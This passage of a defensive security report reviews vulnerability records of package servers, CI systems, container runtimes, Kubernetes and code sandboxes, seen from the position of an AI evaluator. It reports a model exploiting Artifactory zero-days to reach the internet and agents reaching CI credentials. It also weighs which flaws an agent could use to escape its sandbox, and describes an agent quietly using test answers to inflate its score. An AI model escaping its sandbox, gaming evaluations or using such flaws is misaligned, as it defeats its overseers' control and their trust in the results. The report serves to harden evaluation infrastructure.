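The same flaw can score 5.7 or 10.0 under this method, depending on who does the scoring. The third change in the table is also somewhat inexact because it uses confidentiality as a stand-in for confinement. Version 4.0 would fit somewhat better because it scores harm to other systems separately. Still, for an evaluator with 43 advisories to review, rescoring is useful for reordering the list. For a single flaw, it is probably quicker to ask whether the agent can reach it and what the agent would gain.

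Environmental metrics don't help much with flaws that are more dangerous in combination, because each flaw is scored separately. According to ToolsLib (2026), a software blog, JFrog warned in its notes on the July release that several of the flaws could together lead to a critical attack where anonymous access was on. That setting is off by default. None of the 13 advisories published that day is rated Critical.

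The published scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest, even before anyone adjusts them. stack.watch gives 8.5 for one of the August request-forgery flaws and 3.5 for the other. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65922* describes the damage to integrity as low, but its score of 7.1 is calculated with that damage rated high. Rating it low reduces the score to 5.4, the figure in *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026), and moves the flaw from High to Medium. JFrog scored CVE-2023-42661 at 7.2 on the assumption that the attacker needed high privileges, while stack.watch lists it at 8.8, the usual score when an ordinary login is enough.

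### What attackers chose to use

Records of exploitation offer a rough check on the severity scores. stack.watch shows two Artifactory flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The listing of CVE-2026-82329 is unsurprising, since it scored 9.8 and could let an attacker with no login become an administrator under default settings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that CISA added the flaw on 2 September, five days after JFrog published it.

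The other entry, which had arrived on 27 August, is more surprising. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives it a Medium score of 5.3. The flaw let a logged-in user write files outside the server's container image cache. Anyone who had worked through JFrog's August list from the highest score down would have reached it after more than half of the other entries. Smith (2026) reports in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* that by mid-September attackers were using three Artifactory flaws, all with patches.

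Neither of the two KEV entries covers the flaws that JFrog published in July, although an agent had used some of them. *Advisory NCSC-2026-0272* (2026), from the Dutch national cyber centre (NCSC-NL), reports, citing OpenAI, that a model exploited them as zero-days to reach the internet. Yet MITRE's *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026), the record for one of the July flaws, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment minutes after the record appeared, and the public evidence doesn't establish that the agent used this flaw. Still, the assessment shows that an agent's break-in may have little effect on the fields that defenders sort by.

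CISA's instructions for CVE-2026-66384 also tell organisations to evaluate each system's exposure to the internet, which is sensible if attackers come from outside. A package proxy deep inside an evaluator's network has little internet exposure and may get lower priority, even though the agents that might attack it can already reach it. Evaluators also need to assess each system's exposure to agents.

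### Nexus, Harbor and Distribution

Sonatype's Nexus Repository, which does much the same job as Artifactory, has had similar vulnerabilities. CVE-2019-7238 let someone without a login run code on a Nexus server, and CVE-2020-10199 let a user with an ordinary account do so. Both are in the KEV catalogue. In 2024 Sonatype disclosed CVE-2024-4956, which let someone without a login read system files from the server.

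Harbor is an open-source container registry. In versions affected by CVE-2019-16097, ordinary users could create administrator accounts if Harbor managed its own logins and allowed self-registration. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 6.5, the same as the Artifactory request-forgery flaws, and the score is about as misleading here as it is for those. CVE-2020-13788, a request-forgery flaw with narrower effects, let someone who could edit a project use Harbor to probe other machines on the internal network.

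Distribution, the registry server on which Harbor builds, is much simpler. Its best-known recent flaw, CVE-2023-2253, let a user exhaust the server's memory with one kind of query. A crash like that can ruin an evaluation but doesn't let an agent escape. Distribution has no built-in user accounts or project administrators, so there are fewer privileges to escalate. This is an advantage for an evaluator who only needs to store images, but someone has to add the missing access controls, and those can have flaws too.

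The record doesn't support a ranking of these products. Artifactory's list is the longest partly because an unusual number of its vulnerabilities were disclosed in 2026. The records show that privilege escalation from an ordinary login is a recurring problem in this type of software, so an evaluator who switched from Artifactory to Nexus because of the July incident would be moving to another product with a history of such flaws.

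An agent may also be unable to reach a flaw in Harbor, since the host machine normally pulls the images. That protection is lost when one server holds both packages and images, as Artifactory often does. An agent that takes over the server through its package service may be able to replace the images for later runs.

### More flaws, or more searching?

stack.watch counts no Artifactory CVEs for 2025 and 44 for 2026. (The extra one, compared with JFrog's 43, is an advisory from January.) Taken literally, this would mean that a flawless product became a dreadful one within months. The evidence favours a duller explanation, which is that few people were looking hard in 2025 and several capable teams were looking in 2026.

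The affected versions are one reason to think so. For 34 of the 43 advisories from July and August, JFrog's summary table gives no earliest affected version. Some of these flaws must be newer than that suggests, because a vendor may leave out the earliest version when it hasn't worked out which release introduced the flaw. But many were probably present throughout 2025, when the count was zero.

New code contributed a small part of the burst. JFrog lists three of the flaws only for the 7.161 branch, the newest at the time, while older branches were still supported.

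Publication dates also distort the record. At least six of the 43 advisories describe flaws that JFrog had already fixed in builds before the July release but disclosed later, alongside the new ones. A chart of disclosures by month therefore partly reflects JFrog's publishing schedule.

The finders' names are better evidence that the number of advisories depends on who looks for vulnerabilities. Two teams reported 12 of the 20 older Artifactory advisories: researchers at Michelin, the tyre company, reported seven, and researchers at Apple reported five. If those teams had worked on something else, the table would have had eight entries at the start of 2026, and Artifactory would have looked much safer with the same code.

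More teams reported flaws in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, from the July batch, credits Matthew Bryant of OpenAI, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026), from August, credits his colleague Kostya Kortchinsky. Uri Katz of Oligo Security found CVE-2026-65922 and the cache-poisoning flaw scored 8.8. Lutra Security's *Potential unauthorized artifact access in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) credits a researcher at the security firm NetSPI. Oligo had reported its flaws to JFrog on 25 June, according to Mascellino, so at least one outside team was at work before the July incident became public. The publicity may then have attracted others, but the records don't show which teams it attracted and which were already at work.

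AI probably made the vulnerabilities easier to find. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) states that OpenAI's models identified the zero-days and calls AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". JFrog has an interest in that framing, since a bug reflects less badly on its product if it took a remarkable discoverer to find it. But the published credits for the vulnerabilities give the claim some support. Lutra Security's *Potential insecure deserialization in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) credits Ben Morris "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" with finding one of the August flaws.

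If searching explains most of the burst, the important number is how many flaws remain, which can't be determined from a count of disclosures. A standard way to estimate the total number of flaws comes from counting animals. If one team finds *a* flaws, a second team working independently finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. If two teams each find 20 flaws and share 15, the estimate is about 27, so they have probably found most of them. If they share only two, the estimate is 200.

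Nobody has published how often different teams found the same flaws in Artifactory. Little overlap could suggest that many flaws remain undiscovered, but the credits on the 2026 records are weak evidence of it. They mostly name one team each, but a vendor may credit only the first to report a flaw, and nobody can rediscover a flaw in a version that has already fixed it. JFrog could settle much of the question by publishing how many of the reports it received were duplicates. Without that, the best public clue to how many flaws remain is the October release, which fixed several more high-severity problems two months after the August advisories.

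## The vulnerability record of continuous-integration systems

CI systems run other people's code while holding valuable credentials, so they are dangerous even when they work correctly, whereas package servers are dangerous mainly when they contain a flaw. A build downloads new code, installs its dependencies and runs its tests, and any of these can contain arbitrary commands. The same system often holds logins for publishing the result, as METR's does for its task images, or for installing it on live servers.

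An attacker may succeed by exploiting a customer's unsafe configuration, even if the CI product itself has no flaw. The maker of a product such as Jenkins or TeamCity fixes mistakes in its code with an update. Updating doesn't remove unsafe configuration, such as a cloud key that never expires or a runner that keeps files from one job to the next.

### Flaws in the products

The table lists some of the most important flaws in three products that customers can run on their own servers.

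| Flaw | Weakness | Access required | Possible gain | Fixed in | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2021-39935 | Server-side request forgery | No login | Requests sent from the server | 14.5.2 and two older branches | Yes |
| TeamCity, CVE-2023-42793 | Login bypass | No login | Control of the server | 2023.05.4 | Yes |
| GitLab, CVE-2023-7028 | Faulty password reset | No login | Another user's account | 16.7.2 and older branches | Yes |
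| Jenkins, CVE-2024-23897 | Exposure of files | No login | Files from the controller, including secrets | 2.442 and 2.426.3 | Yes |
| TeamCity, CVE-2024-27198 | Login bypass | No login | Control of the server | 2023.11.4 | Yes |
| TeamCity, CVE-2026-44413 | Exposure of the server's API | Ordinary login | Parts of the API opened to unauthorised users | 2026.1 | Not known |
| TeamCity, CVE-2026-63077 | Unsafe deserialization | No login | Commands run on the server | 2025.11.7 and 2026.1.3 | Yes |
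| Jenkins Pipeline plugin, CVE-2026-136834 | Escape from a script sandbox | Permission to define and run pipelines | Code run on the controller | Plugin update, November 2026 | Not known |
| Jenkins Gradle plugin, CVE-2026-136836 | Unsafe reading of XML files | Control of files in a build's workspace | Secrets from the controller, or requests sent from it | Plugin update, November 2026 | Not known |
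| TeamCity, CVE-2026-136858 | Impersonation of a build machine | No login | Build secrets and altered software | 2026.1.7, 2026.2.3 and 2026.3 | Attempts seen |

According to NVD (2024), the 2024 Jenkins flaw lets attackers without a login read files on the controller, where Jenkins keeps its passwords. Reading a file is less powerful than running a command, but the file may contain credentials for other systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in Jenkins and Jenkins LTS* (2024) lists the flaw as exploited in the wild.

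JetBrains's TeamCity appears five times. In December 2023, US, British and Polish agencies warned that Russia's foreign intelligence service was exploiting CVE-2023-42793. A login bypass disclosed the next year had public exploit code, and Tenable's *CVE-2024-27198, CVE-2024-27199* reported real attacks within three days of the disclosure.

JetBrains' *High-Severity Security Issue Affecting TeamCity On-Premises (CVE-2026-44413)* (2026) describes a flaw that required a login to exploit. Help Net Security's *JetBrains TeamCity vulnerability allows privilege escalation, API exposure (CVE-2026-44413)* points out that some TeamCity servers have guest access switched on, which lets anyone enter without a password. This unsafe setting removes the main obstacle to exploiting the flaw.

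The flaw of July 2026 was worse. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63077* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8 and lists every self-hosted version of TeamCity as affected. The flaw was in the protocol that build machines use to request work from the server. (TeamCity calls these machines "build agents", but they are not AI agents.) JetBrains' *CVE-2026-63077* (2026) confirms attacks on unpatched servers. *Australia Warns of Active Exploitation of Critical TeamCity Server Flaw* (Coker, 2026) reports that by late August the Australian government had also issued a warning, following a similar one from the US.

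JetBrains itself was one of the victims. Antipov (2026) reports in *JetBrains забыла обновить собственный TeamCity* that the company had not installed the patch on one of its own TeamCity servers, and that attackers took cloud keys, a backup and developers' data. An evaluator with a small infrastructure team could easily make the same mistake.

On 2 December 2026 JetBrains disclosed another critical flaw in the connection between the TeamCity server and its build machines. ThreatRoundup's *TeamCity Flaw Lets Strangers Pose as Your Build Agents* (2026) reports that an attacker could pose as an authorised machine, displace the real one and receive the secrets meant for its builds. It gives the flaw an EPSS score of about 1.5%, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit it within 30 days. KBY Technologies' *TeamCity CVE-2026-136858 Exploited* reports that the security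 firm watchTowr saw attempts about a day after disclosure. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee much time to patch, though one such case doesn't discredit the estimates.

Because of a flaw in its password reset, GitLab could send reset emails to unverified addresses. GitLab rated the flaw's severity 10.0, the maximum, and released the fix in January 2024. The flaw entered the KEV catalogue on 1 May, according to GCVE.

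Exploiting Jenkins's recent flaws requires a position closer to an insider's. On 25 November 2026 the project disclosed 21 CVEs in 11 plugins and rated seven of them High, according to Security NEXT's *「Jenkins」の11プラグインに脆弱性* (2026). Plugins are optional add-ons, and like Artifactory's package formats, each one adds code that may contain mistakes. Jenkins (2026) describes two ways out of the sandbox that lets users write pipeline scripts without gaining control of the controller. One existed because a September fix was incomplete. Jenkins scored that flaw 7.5, and CISA scored it 9.9. The lower score is partly justified, since the flaw works only in the rare case that suitable code is already installed. But it also assumes that the damage stays within one security boundary, which is odd because escaping a sandbox normally means crossing one.

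GitHub Actions has a different record, in that most of the public cases concern code that customers chose to run on the service. Exceptions include CVE-2026-3854, which SecurityWeek describes as a remote code execution flaw that affected GitHub.com. GitHub runs the service and can fix flaws in it without its customers' help, so customers may have nothing to patch.

### The tj-actions/changed-files compromise

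An action is a ready-made step, often written by someone outside the organisation, that a GitHub pipeline can call by name. The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that differ between two versions of a project. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker took it over in March 2025, when more than 23,000 repositories were using it.

The attacker had obtained a credential belonging to the project's bot account. BeyondMachines reports that a maintainer could not say how. A likely explanation is that the attack began with another action, from the reviewdog project, which was malicious for just under two hours on 11 March. CISA (2025) covers both compromises. TAG Security's *tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise* classifies the case as a chain of several weak links.

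The attacker used the credential to change the action's code and point many of its existing version tags at the altered copy. Like tags on container images, these tags can be moved, so a pipeline could use the same version tag as the day before and fetch the attacker's code, with no change to its configuration.

That code collected secrets from the runner and printed them in the build log. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that investigators found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to another machine, but anyone can read the logs of a public repository. The code first had to download the script that collected the secrets, so an evaluator could have prevented the leak by limiting the runner's outgoing traffic to a few approved addresses.

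StepSecurity, whose software monitors runners, noticed the download because it came from an unexpected address. The firm dated the start of the attack to about 16:00 UTC on 14 March. GitHub removed the action 22 hours later, and a clean copy was available that evening.

The exposed credentials included cloud access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, private encryption keys and tokens for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The security firm Endor Labs counted only 218 repositories that leaked secrets, about 1% of the 23,000 that used the action, and found that most of the secrets were short-lived GitHub tokens. The count presumably leaves out private repositories, whose logs outsiders can't read. A social-media post reproduced by Intruder gives the same number and names Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, as the first target.

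The advisory copied by Ecosyste.ms gives 23,000 as the number of repositories that used the action. BeyondMachines describes them as organisations that the attack affected, which confuses exposure with loss.

CISA told affected organisations to find the pipelines that had used the action and identify which secrets those pipelines had exposed. Organisations had to replace those secrets, because removing the malicious code did not disable keys that had already been copied. Pipelines that specified an exact earlier commit instead of a tag would have kept running the old code.

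Both compromised actions have CVE numbers and KEV entries, although neither case involved a bug in GitHub Actions itself. The service ran the code its customers had asked for, with the permissions they had given it.

### Similar attacks in 2026

The closest match in 2026 is the compromise of trivy-action, a GitHub action that checks software for known vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* traced a burst of alerts on 19 March to GitHub runners running the altered action. People often use trivy-action to scan container images, so an evaluator who checked task images before publishing them could have run the altered version in a workflow that also had access to the registry login.

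In May, attackers redirected the version tags of actions from the actions-cool project, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. The malicious code took credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. Strict limits on outgoing traffic could have prevented this theft too.

Other attackers added their own pipelines to victims' repositories. ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes one such campaign in May. In the autumn, attackers used more than 500 accounts to plant credential-stealing pipelines in tens of thousands of repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

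Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* may describe the same campaign. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that 4,837 compromised accounts proposed changes to 61,764 repositories and that the attack succeeded in at least 1,835. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the code ran in those repositories and stole CI secrets and cloud credentials.

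### How common unsafe pipelines are

Those totals imply a success rate of about 3%, but this is a poor measure of unsafe configuration. Some of the stolen accounts may have had legitimate rights in the repositories they were used to attack, in which case even a carefully configured pipeline could have run the attacker's code.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) examined 447,238 pipelines in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of the pipelines had permission to change the repository when they should have had read-only access. GitHub has since made read-only access the default for new repositories, so the share is probably lower now. The study also found that 97% of the repositories used at least one action from a creator whom GitHub had not verified. Such actions aren't necessarily unsafe, but their wide use means that a compromise like the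 one of tj-actions could affect almost any repository.

None of these figures covers long-lived secrets or runners shared between jobs, which may matter more to an evaluator. If a key lasts for years instead of expiring with the job, an attacker who steals it can still access the registry long after the evaluation has ended.

### What an agent could use

If a CI job launches an evaluation whenever a new version of a model is ready, how much of this vulnerability record applies depends mostly on where the agent's commands run.

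If evaluations run on a separate cluster, as in METR's Hawk, the agent has no reason to contact the CI system. Flaws that need no login could still matter if the sandbox can connect to the CI server, so the evaluator should check that this connection is blocked. The GitLab password-reset flaw is harder to exploit from a sealed sandbox because the agent would also need a mailbox it can read.

The risk is much greater if the sandbox is on the runner itself, because the runner has to contact the CI server to receive work and a firewall can't simply block that connection. Both critical TeamCity flaws of 2026 were in the connection between the server and its build machines. A good sandbox would keep the agent away from this connection, but an agent that escaped to the runner, or that the job started there without a sandbox, would have all the network access these flaws required.

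That agent might not need a flaw in TeamCity, because the job's secrets may be in the runner's files or memory. In the July 2026 incident, agents reached CI credentials.

An attacker could exploit the Gradle flaw in Jenkins only on servers with an optional feature switched on, and only by controlling files that the controller reads when it fetches a project's source code. In a coding evaluation, the agent has that control if Jenkins later fetches and builds its changes. If the agent can also edit the pipeline's instructions, it may be able to define what the next job does.

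Most agents would lack the access needed for the rest. The Jenkins sandbox escapes required permission to write pipeline scripts, which an agent under test has no obvious reason to hold. Taking over a popular action requires write access to somebody else's repository, and an agent in a sealed sandbox can't reach GitHub. Attacks like the tj-actions compromise still endanger evaluators, mainly because an outsider could steal their secrets or tamper with their images before the agent starts.

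### Attacks that nobody noticed

All seven flaws in the table with known attacks or attempted attacks needed no login. The other three needed an account, permission to define pipelines or control of build files. Two of those three became public only ten days ago, so attackers have had little time to use them. Attackers who scan the internet for victims also prefer flaws that work without an account, and KEV entries mostly reflect their activity, so the catalogue is least informative about the flaws that best suit someone who already has access.

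A listing can also come very late. CISA (2026) added GitLab's request-forgery flaw to the catalogue in February 2026, more than four years after GitLab had fixed it. The entry doesn't show whether attackers had only just begun to exploit the flaw or defenders had only just noticed.

The tj-actions case was unusually visible because the malicious code contacted an unexpected destination from machines that StepSecurity was monitoring and left evidence in public logs, where researchers could count the victims. An attacker who quietly copied one key from one private pipeline would probably not appear in any of these records.

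GitHub says the past year's attackers sought credentials both to spread their malware and to use later. Victims therefore have a chance to notice the theft when a stolen key is used elsewhere. If an agent found a test's answers on a build machine and used them only to raise its score, there would be no stolen key to notice, and the evaluator might see only a good result.

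## The vulnerability record of container runtimes and orchestration tools

Package servers and CI systems are outside the sandbox. The container runtime, the program that starts containers, creates the sandbox. The orchestrator decides which machine the sandbox runs on and what it can connect to. A flaw in either the runtime or the orchestrator can let an agent out without going through any neighbouring service.

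### What separates a container from its host

The Linux kernel treats a container as an ordinary process with restrictions. Namespaces give it its own view of files, network connections and other processes, and control groups cap its memory and processor time. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into a few dozen capabilities, and a container normally gets only some of them. A seccomp filter blocks certain system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A security module such as AppArmor or SELinux can further restrict what the process may access.

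The kernel that enforces these restrictions also handles the container's system calls. Docker's default filter leaves most of these calls available because ordinary programs need them. A bug in the code that handles any of these calls may let a process take over the kernel, and with it every other container on the machine. An agent that took over a virtual machine's kernel would still need to exploit a second flaw to reach the host.

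By default, root inside a Docker container is the same user as root on the host, but with fewer privileges. A user namespace maps it to an ordinary user on the host, so a process that escapes the container has few privileges there. Docker and Kubernetes both support user namespaces, but administrators have to turn them on.

An orchestrator adds a control plane, the group of services that run the cluster. In Kubernetes, the API server receives instructions, a database stores the cluster's state and secrets, and the kubelet on each machine starts the containers. Anyone with full control of the API server can read every secret, delete the network rules and start a container with full access to any machine. An agent that breaks out of a container at first gains access only to the machine running it. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warns that the agent could then reach the kubelet,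 then the other containers on that machine, and potentially the whole cluster.

### runc

Docker and Kubernetes normally use the same small program, runc, to start containers. Aleksa Sarai, one of its maintainers, announced all the runc flaws below. *CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019) described a flaw that let a malicious container replace runc on the host and run code there as root. The default AppArmor rules did not block the attack, but user namespaces did. Sarai gave vendors working exploit code to test their fixes and scheduled the code's public release for a week after the patch.

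Five years later, Sarai (2024) announced CVE-2024-21626 in *runc*. The vulnerability allowed full breakouts because runc leaked a reference to the host's files into the container. NVD's *CVE-2024-21626 Detail* gives it a score of 8.6.

For both flaws, an attacker could hide the attack in an image and wait for someone to start a container from it. An attacker who already controlled a running container could sometimes wait for someone else to run a command inside it. CVSS counts that as user interaction and lowers the score. This is fair for an ordinary server, where an administrator may rarely run such a command. In an Inspect evaluation, however, the harness runs commands in the agent's container throughout the run, so an evaluator should set user interaction to "none". This raises the 2024 flaw's score from 8.6 to 9.3, which is rated Critical.

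*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws in November 2025 that allowed full breakouts: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. Each let an attacker bypass runc's restrictions on writing to special files that control the kernel. All three required a container with custom mounts, which are extra files or folders attached when it starts. An agent cannot choose the mounts of a container that the evaluator configured. But the instructions for building an image can also request custom mounts, so a coding evaluation that builds images from an agent's instructions would meet this condition.

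The runc maintainers knew that an attack like CVE-2025-52881 was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work, but researchers reported the flaw before a full fix was ready. An evaluator who read only CVE records would not have learned of the risk until the CVE was published.

Each of the three scored 7.3, but Sarai cautions that the scores are from runc's point of view and would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. LXC, another container runtime, appears to have similar bugs but does not class them as security issues because, as a matter of policy, it considers containers without user namespaces insecure. A product's CVE count therefore depends partly on the security guarantees its developers make.

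The main runc vulnerability of 2026 is milder. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, describes a flaw that let a malicious image make limited changes to files on the host. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) gives it a severity score of 3.3 and notes that attackers can't exploit it under Docker.

### The kernel flaw of April 2026

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a privilege-escalation flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code, was much worse. It let an ordinary user alter the in-memory copy of any file they could read, so every program on the machine saw the altered version while the file on disk stayed the same. Docker (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit it using only what a default container provides.

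The altered file was also visible to the host and to any other container that used it, including containers started from the same image. Evaluators often start many sandboxes from one image, so an agent in one run could have changed how programs behaved in another run on the same machine. That could distort scores even if no agent escaped its container.

Microsoft (2026) warned that the flaw could help attackers break out of containers. An employee of Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes product called OpenShift, tried to do this. Red Hat (2026) reported that the flaw was exploitable and that customers' default controls probably would not stop it.

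Careful configuration didn't necessarily stop the attack either. *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news article reporting that neither Kubernetes' strictest standard security profile nor its default seccomp filter blocked it. Monitoring tools that compare files on disk would not have detected it.

The published score of 7.8 is based on the assumption that the damage stays within one security boundary, which fits a laptop better than a machine running many sandboxes. Changing only that assumption raises the score to 8.8.

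The Copy Fail flaw had been in Linux since 2017. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis. A fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April 2026, but many distributions had not yet shipped it when the flaw and a working exploit became public on 29 April. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue two days later, citing active exploitation.

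Docker tried to protect customers still waiting for a new kernel. Its first update blocked too much and broke networking for many 32-bit programs. A second, version 29.4.3, blocked the vulnerable feature more precisely but still needed a security module on the host for full protection. Docker says the kernel update is the real fix.

### NVIDIA's container toolkit

Most agents don't need a GPU in their sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. Some tasks do need one, such as training a small model. The machines for these tasks usually run the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Part of the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host while a container starts.

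NVD's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024) describes a race condition in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets an attacker change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. In the default configuration, a crafted container image could gain access to the host's files. Setups that used the Container Device Interface, a different way of attaching devices, were not affected. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* records a second race condition that was also exploitable with default settings.

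A third vulnerability followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5 and lists low privileges as the requirement for exploiting it. It offers no suitable workaround, so evaluators have to install the update.

CVE-2025-23266 arose because a privileged part of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit trusted settings from the container image. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.0. The security firm Wiz found the flaw, and its *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious image could gain full root access to the host. Wiz was most concerned about cloud providers that let customers run their own images on shared GPUs.

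Wiz also says that internet exposure is irrelevant when deciding which machines to patch first, and recommends starting with those that run untrusted or public images. This advice suits evaluators much better than CISA's emphasis on internet exposure in the Artifactory case. An evaluator usually chooses the image, but may take it from a public benchmark with hundreds of images that nobody in the organisation has inspected.

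### Kubernetes and its add-ons

The best-known flaw in Kubernetes itself is CVE-2018-1002105, which Snyk's *A serious security flaw in runC can result in root privilege escalation* (2019) dates to 3 December 2018. The API server mishandled some forwarded connections, which let a user send further requests with the server's own authority. Anyone with permission to run commands in one container could take over the others on the same machine. With the default settings of the time, some attacks on add-on services needed no login. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8, and the project fixed it in versions 1.10.11, 1.11.5 and 1.12.3.

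An ingress controller routes traffic from outside a cluster to the right application. The Kubernetes project's own controller, ingress-nginx, was running in more than 40% of clusters when Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) announced a flaw in it with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Combined with other flaws disclosed that day, it gave anything on the cluster's internal network a good chance of taking over the cluster without a login. By default, the controller could read every secret in the cluster. Versions 1.12.1 and 1.11.5 fixed the flaws, and administrators who could not update could turn off the vulnerable feature.

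An agent's container is normally on that internal network, so an evaluator with an unpatched controller and no rules restricting traffic between containers would have given every agent the access this attack required. Hawk's default network rules should have blocked the connection.

One or two people had maintained the add-on in their free time. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) announced that the project would retire it in March 2026 and release no security fixes afterwards. About half of cloud environments of this kind still relied on it. Existing installations keep working, so an evaluator may not notice that one is running.

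As of 26 August 2026, the six newest entries in the Kubernetes project's list of CVEs all concerned such extras. Four were flaws in ingress-nginx, and two were flaws in drivers that connect clusters to network storage. Kubernetes scores the newest, one of the storage flaws, at 6.5. Exploiting it required high privileges, which an agent should not have.

The list has also contained mistakes. DaoCloud's *Reconciling the Past* reproduces a notice that the records for a few older flaws named a fixed version when no fix existed. The project planned to correct them on 1 June 2026. Before then, an evaluator's security scanner could have reported a vulnerable cluster as safe.

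### Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work, such as model training, across many machines. By default, anyone who could reach its job service over the network could submit code, and Ray would run it. Security researchers reported the missing login in 2023, and it received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run the code it receives, and its documentation told users to keep clusters on trusted networks and enforce security outside Ray. The CVE record is marked "disputed".

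Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for about seven months, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the dispute over the vulnerability had made matters worse, because some security scanners did not warn customers about the disputed entry. In November 2025, Oligo reported another campaign and said that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Ray has since gained an optional login.

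Oligo's evidence shows that many users didn't follow the documentation, and requiring a login by default would have protected a lot of them. But Anyscale was right that Ray was not designed to resist a hostile program on its own network, so an agent under evaluation should not be on that network. A login would help, but an agent with a valid one could still submit code.

### Software built for model-written code

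Products built specifically to run or grade code that a language model wrote have also had serious flaws, even though they are designed for untrusted code.

Terrarium is an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere that runs Python code inside a Docker container. Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution* relays an advisory from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosures. Submitted code could escape the restricted Python environment and run commands as root in the container, and might then reach other services on the container's network. An attacker would need a further weakness to get onto the host. Nobody maintains Terrarium any more, and CERT/CC could not arrange a patch.

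Agenta, an open-source platform for developing and evaluating applications built on language models, lets users write their own scoring code. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* reports that this code could escape its restricted Python environment because Agenta had wrongly approved a widely used package. Version 0.48.1 fixed the flaw. Most agents could not have exploited it, because a person normally writes the scoring code and the agent only supplies the answer. A model could have done so if an evaluator had asked it to write the scorer to save time.

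Terrarium and Agenta both tried to confine code with language-level restrictions. Languages such as Python and JavaScript offer many indirect ways to reach a forbidden function, and it is very hard to block them all. Terrarium's container provided a second barrier. An evaluator who uses a restricted language environment should assume it will fail and check what the code could then reach.

Vercel Sandbox runs code in microVMs, which gives it a stronger host boundary, but the flaw reported in October 2026 was in its network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data* (Smalley, 2026) describes research by AIR, a security startup. An agent could exploit the way an approved server checked digital certificates to make that server pass data to an unapproved one. The filter did not detect this because the sandbox never contacted the unapproved server.

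AIR knew of no real attacks but could not rule them out. It said Vercel needed time to work out a fix. AIR sells AI security, and its demonstration depended on an approved server behaving in a particular way. The flaw therefore doesn't make every list of approved hosts useless, but an evaluator has to consider what each approved server might do with the data it receives.

### How often default settings were enough

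| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Enough with default settings? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2019-5736 | A malicious image, or a container in which someone else runs a command | Yes | Patch of February 2019 |
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | The same | Yes | 1.1.12 |
| runc, three flaws of November 2025 | A malicious image or build file with custom mounts | No | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
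| runc, CVE-2026-41579 | A malicious image | Not under Docker | 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 |
| Linux, CVE-2026-31431 | Any program in a container | Yes | 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 |
| NVIDIA, CVE-2024-0132 | A malicious image | Yes | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| NVIDIA, CVE-2025-23359 | A malicious image | Yes | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA, CVE-2025-23266 | A malicious image | Yes | 1.17.8 |
| NVIDIA, CVE-2026-24260 | Low privileges | Not stated | 1.19.1 |
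| Kubernetes, CVE-2018-1002105 | A connection to the API server, and for some attacks a login | Yes | 1.10.11, 1.11.5 and 1.12.3 |
| ingress-nginx, CVE-2025-1974 | A connection to the cluster's internal network | Yes, where installed | 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | A connection to the job service | Yes | Disputed, optional login added later |
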